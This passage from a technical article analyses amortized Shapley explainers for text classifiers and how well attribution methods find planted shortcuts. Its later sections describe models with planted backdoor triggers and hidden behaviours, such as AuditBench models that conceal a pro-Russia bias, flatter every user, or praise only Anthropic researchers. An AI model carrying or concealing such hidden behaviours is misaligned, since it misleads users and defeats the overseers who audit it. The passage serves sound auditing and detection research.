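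For the edit test, the analyst picks 300 of the 2,000 reviews at random and makes two versions of each. One replaces "voucher" with "receipt", and the other makes a similar change to another neutral noun. The first edit changes the predicted label in 24 reviews and the second in 3. The analyst also adds either "I paid with a voucher" or "I paid by card" to 300 reviews that don't mention vouchers. If the voucher sentence lowers the output more, the wording itself has an effect, and the pattern isn't due only to other features that voucher reviews share.

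The times below use the speeds that Yang and colleagues measured on Yelp:

| Step | Reviews | Model evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for the explainer, once | 5,000 | 18.8 million | 255 hours |
| Screening with the explainer | 100,000 | None | 1.4 hours |
| Resampling with SVS-25 | 2,000 | 7.5 million | 102 hours |
| Edits | 600 | 1,200 | 1 minute |

Scoring all 100,000 reviews with SVS-25 would take about 5,100 hours.

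The resampling can use far fewer evaluations, because the analyst needs only the average score of one word. For each review, one random order is enough. The analyst shows the classifier the tokens that come before "voucher" in that order and evaluates it with and without the word. This takes 4,000 evaluations, or about three minutes instead of 102 hours.

The same idea works for the screen, where one random order per review gives every token an unbiased but noisy score. The noise averages out for words that appear in many reviews. This takes 15.1 million evaluations, or about 204 hours, which is less than computing the explainer's labels would take. A company that has no explainer and needs only one screen of this size therefore shouldn't train an explainer for it. An explainer saves time over using one order per review only after about 126,000 reviews.

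### Errors that averaging doesn't remove

Suppose "kiosk" also appears in 2,000 reviews and its exact scores also average −0.04, but the explainer's scores for it average −0.01. The explainer's errors then have a shared part of +0.03. Assume that they also vary from review to review with a standard deviation of 0.05. Scores from a single random order have no shared error, but a standard deviation of 0.20. The table shows the typical error in the word's average:

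| Reviews containing the word | One random order per review | Amortized explainer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.058 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| 2,000 | 0.004 | 0.030 |

The explainer is much more accurate for a single review, but for averages over 42 or more reviews, the estimates from random orders are more accurate. With 2,000 reviews, an error bar based only on the random part of the explainer's error would be about ±0.002, making the wrong average look very precise. Averaging several retrained explainers wouldn't solve the problem, because they make many of the same mistakes.

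"Kiosk" has an average of −0.01, so it would probably not stand out in the screen, and the analyst would never resample it. Checking only the flagged words therefore can't show what the explainer missed, so the analyst should also test some unflagged words. Testing 200 common words, with one random context in each of 500 reviews, takes 200,000 evaluations, or 2.7 hours, and gives each word's average a standard error of about 0.009.

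#### A trigger absent from the training set

Rare words are a harder case. If a word appears in one review in 10,000, a training set of 5,000 reviews has a 61% chance of not containing it. A 95% chance of including it at least once requires about 30,000 reviews. If the word is missing, the explainer may still encode its meaning from general language training, but nothing in the training set shows that this classifier reacts to it. About ten of the 100,000 reviews would contain the word, and the explainer could give it a score near zero in all of them.

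Two quick checks can catch such a trigger. The first compares the explainer's raw total with the classifier's output, as in the acceptance procedure. Suppose the classifier normally gives a negative review a positive probability of 0.1, the trigger raises this to 0.95, and the fully masked output is 0.5. The explainer's scores would add up to about −0.4, but the correct total is +0.45. The second check lists the words in the new reviews that never appeared in the explainer's training set and masks each occurrence once. This takes about 25 minutes for 30,000 occurrences.

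### Using aggregated scores to predict mistakes

Aggregated attributions may also help to predict when a model is wrong. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, trained a second model, called a calibrator, to do this. They added up the attributions within each category of words, such as proper nouns in the question, and gave the totals to a random forest together with features that describe the text without attributions. The calibrator learned from 500 labelled examples in a domain that was new to the explained model. The table shows how often it correctly judged whether the model's answer was right, averaged over 20 trials:

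| New domain | No attributions | With SHAP | With LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD questions with a misleading sentence added | 63.6% | 69.3% | 70.3% |
| TriviaQA | 71.2% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| HotpotQA | 64.7% | 65.3% | 65.7% |
| QNLI | 74.0% | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| MRPC | 71.8% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

The attributions helped most where a sentence with a false answer was designed to mislead the model. On the other tasks, the gain was less than two percentage points.

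Yang and colleagues used the same kind of calibrator on MRPC. Its accuracy was 68.0% with amortized scores, 67.4% with KS-2000 and 67.3% with constant scores. They conclude that the explainer's scores generalise to new domains.

The 0.6-point gap between the amortized scores and KS-2000 is too small to support this conclusion. Yang and colleagues report neither the number of test pairs nor the variation between trials. In Ye and Durrett's experiments, the gain from SHAP on MRPC had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across trials, twice the size of this gap. If one calibrator was right and the other wrong on 10% of the test pairs, a 0.6-point gap would need about 10,700 pairs to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

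The task is also a poor test of these scores. KS-2000 matches the SVS-25 reference on MNLI much better than the explainer does (0.60 against 0.42), yet it improved the calibrator's accuracy by only 0.1 points over constant scores. If better scores barely change the calibrator's accuracy, that accuracy can't show which scores are better. All three results are close to the 65% that Ye and Durrett report for always giving the more common answer.

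Even a reliable gain could have another cause. The explainer is a language model, so its scores may contain useful information about the two sentences that is unrelated to how the classifier works. Repeating the test with an explainer trained for a different classifier would help distinguish between the two causes.

*CATfOOD* (2023) notes that Ye and Durrett's method is also limited because it reduces token scores to totals for categories of words. This also affects diagnosis, because the total for all proper nouns can hide the score of a single trigger name.

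### Tests with planted shortcuts

Researchers can test attribution methods against a known answer by planting a shortcut in a model. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted special tokens into copies of real texts and made those tokens determine the label. In the simplest case, the label depended on one token. In the other two, it depended on whether two tokens appeared together or on the order of two tokens. The trained models were almost 100% accurate on new texts with the shortcut, while models trained only on the original data were right half the time. This confirmed that the models trained with the shortcut relied on the planted tokens.

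The table shows what share of the planted tokens appeared at the top of the ranking (the first place for one token, the first two for a pair). The models were BERT classifiers, and the ranges cover three datasets:

| Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 99% | 87–99% | 96–100% |
| LIME, 3,000 masks | 98–100% | 59–88% | 71–78% |
| Integrated gradients, best reference | 69–99% | 50–62% | 47–71% |
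| Input-times-gradient | 29–59% | 35–58% | 31–50% |

Gradient length measures how sensitive the output is to a token's embedding, but doesn't show which class the token supports. It did best on BERT but found only about half the tokens in two-token shortcuts on LSTMs, an older type of network. A method that works well on one model therefore may not work as well on another.

An attribution method that ranks a token first in only some of the texts can still be useful in a large screen. Input-times-gradient ranked the single token first in 29% to 59% of the texts. Few words other than strong opinion words are likely to rank first that often in the texts that contain them.

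In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a more realistic shortcut. They trained GPT-2, a small decoder, on film reviews in which certain actors' names always appeared with one label. Planting the names in only 0.3% of the training reviews lowered accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points when a name conflicted with the review's true sentiment. If an amortized explainer were trained on 5,000 of those reviews, only about 15 would contain the shortcut.

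They then tested how well three methods distinguished the planted names from random ones. LIME and their own method both did better than integrated gradients. LIME used 3,000 passes per review, while their method takes one pass and traces the effect of influential attention heads back to tokens. Their method also left a wider gap between the scores of the two groups of names, which makes it easier to choose a threshold.

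*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tested classifiers that combine images and text, and flagged 73.8% of the cases with a text shortcut and every case with an image shortcut. It looked for unusual values in how much each prediction relied on the image or the text as a whole, so these rates don't apply to token scores. There were no false alarms, but each group started with only 10 or 15 inputs, and zero false alarms in 15 inputs is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%.

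#### Audits for hidden behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested tools for finding behaviours that a model doesn't admit to. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The most successful tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. Tools that examine the model's internal activity helped on some models but did worse than the best prompting tools. On the models hardest to audit, the success rate averaged 22.2% across tools.

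Sheshadri et al. didn't include token attribution among their 13 tool configurations. Bastings et al., Eshuijs et al., and Chen and Besenk tested attribution methods, but none tested a sampled Shapley method or an amortized explainer, so their detection rates can't be carried over to amortized Shapley values. Amortized explainers could be tested directly by planting Bastings et al.'s shortcuts in a classifier, training several explainers on texts that contain the shortcuts at different frequencies, and measuring how often each explainer ranks the planted tokens first.

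### What token scores cannot diagnose

If a behaviour is the same for the full text and every masked version, every token's Shapley value for that behaviour is zero. For example, one of the AuditBench models flatters every user. If the value function measures flattery and masking the prompt doesn't reduce it, all the scores are close to zero, even though the flattery is obvious in the replies.

Other behaviours depend on the input as a whole. Another AuditBench model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation gets longer. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that no single token dominates the integrated gradients scores when a model's behaviour depends on input length. Shapley values have the same limitation. If a model reacts only to texts of more than 200 tokens, deleting any token from a 201-token text stops the reaction, so each token receives 1/201 of the effect. If tokens are instead replaced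 with padding that counts towards the length, every token scores zero.

Attribution also requires an input that triggers the behaviour. Some AuditBench models give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. If a user mentions working at Anthropic, the company's name might well receive a high score, but an auditor who screens ordinary prompts wouldn't have such a prompt to score. The agent identified this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another when it had a tool that made the models generate typical user messages, some of which mentioned Anthropic.

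Shapley values depend only on a model's outputs, so they can't show how the model produces an effect. Token scores could have identified the actors' names as the problem in GPT-2, but Eshuijs and colleagues had to change the model's internal activity to find that a few attention heads in its later layers responded to the names and pushed the model towards a label. Switching off the influential heads reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 percentage points to 6. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) also reports interventions on internal activity, which eliminated planted objectives in all six cases tested.
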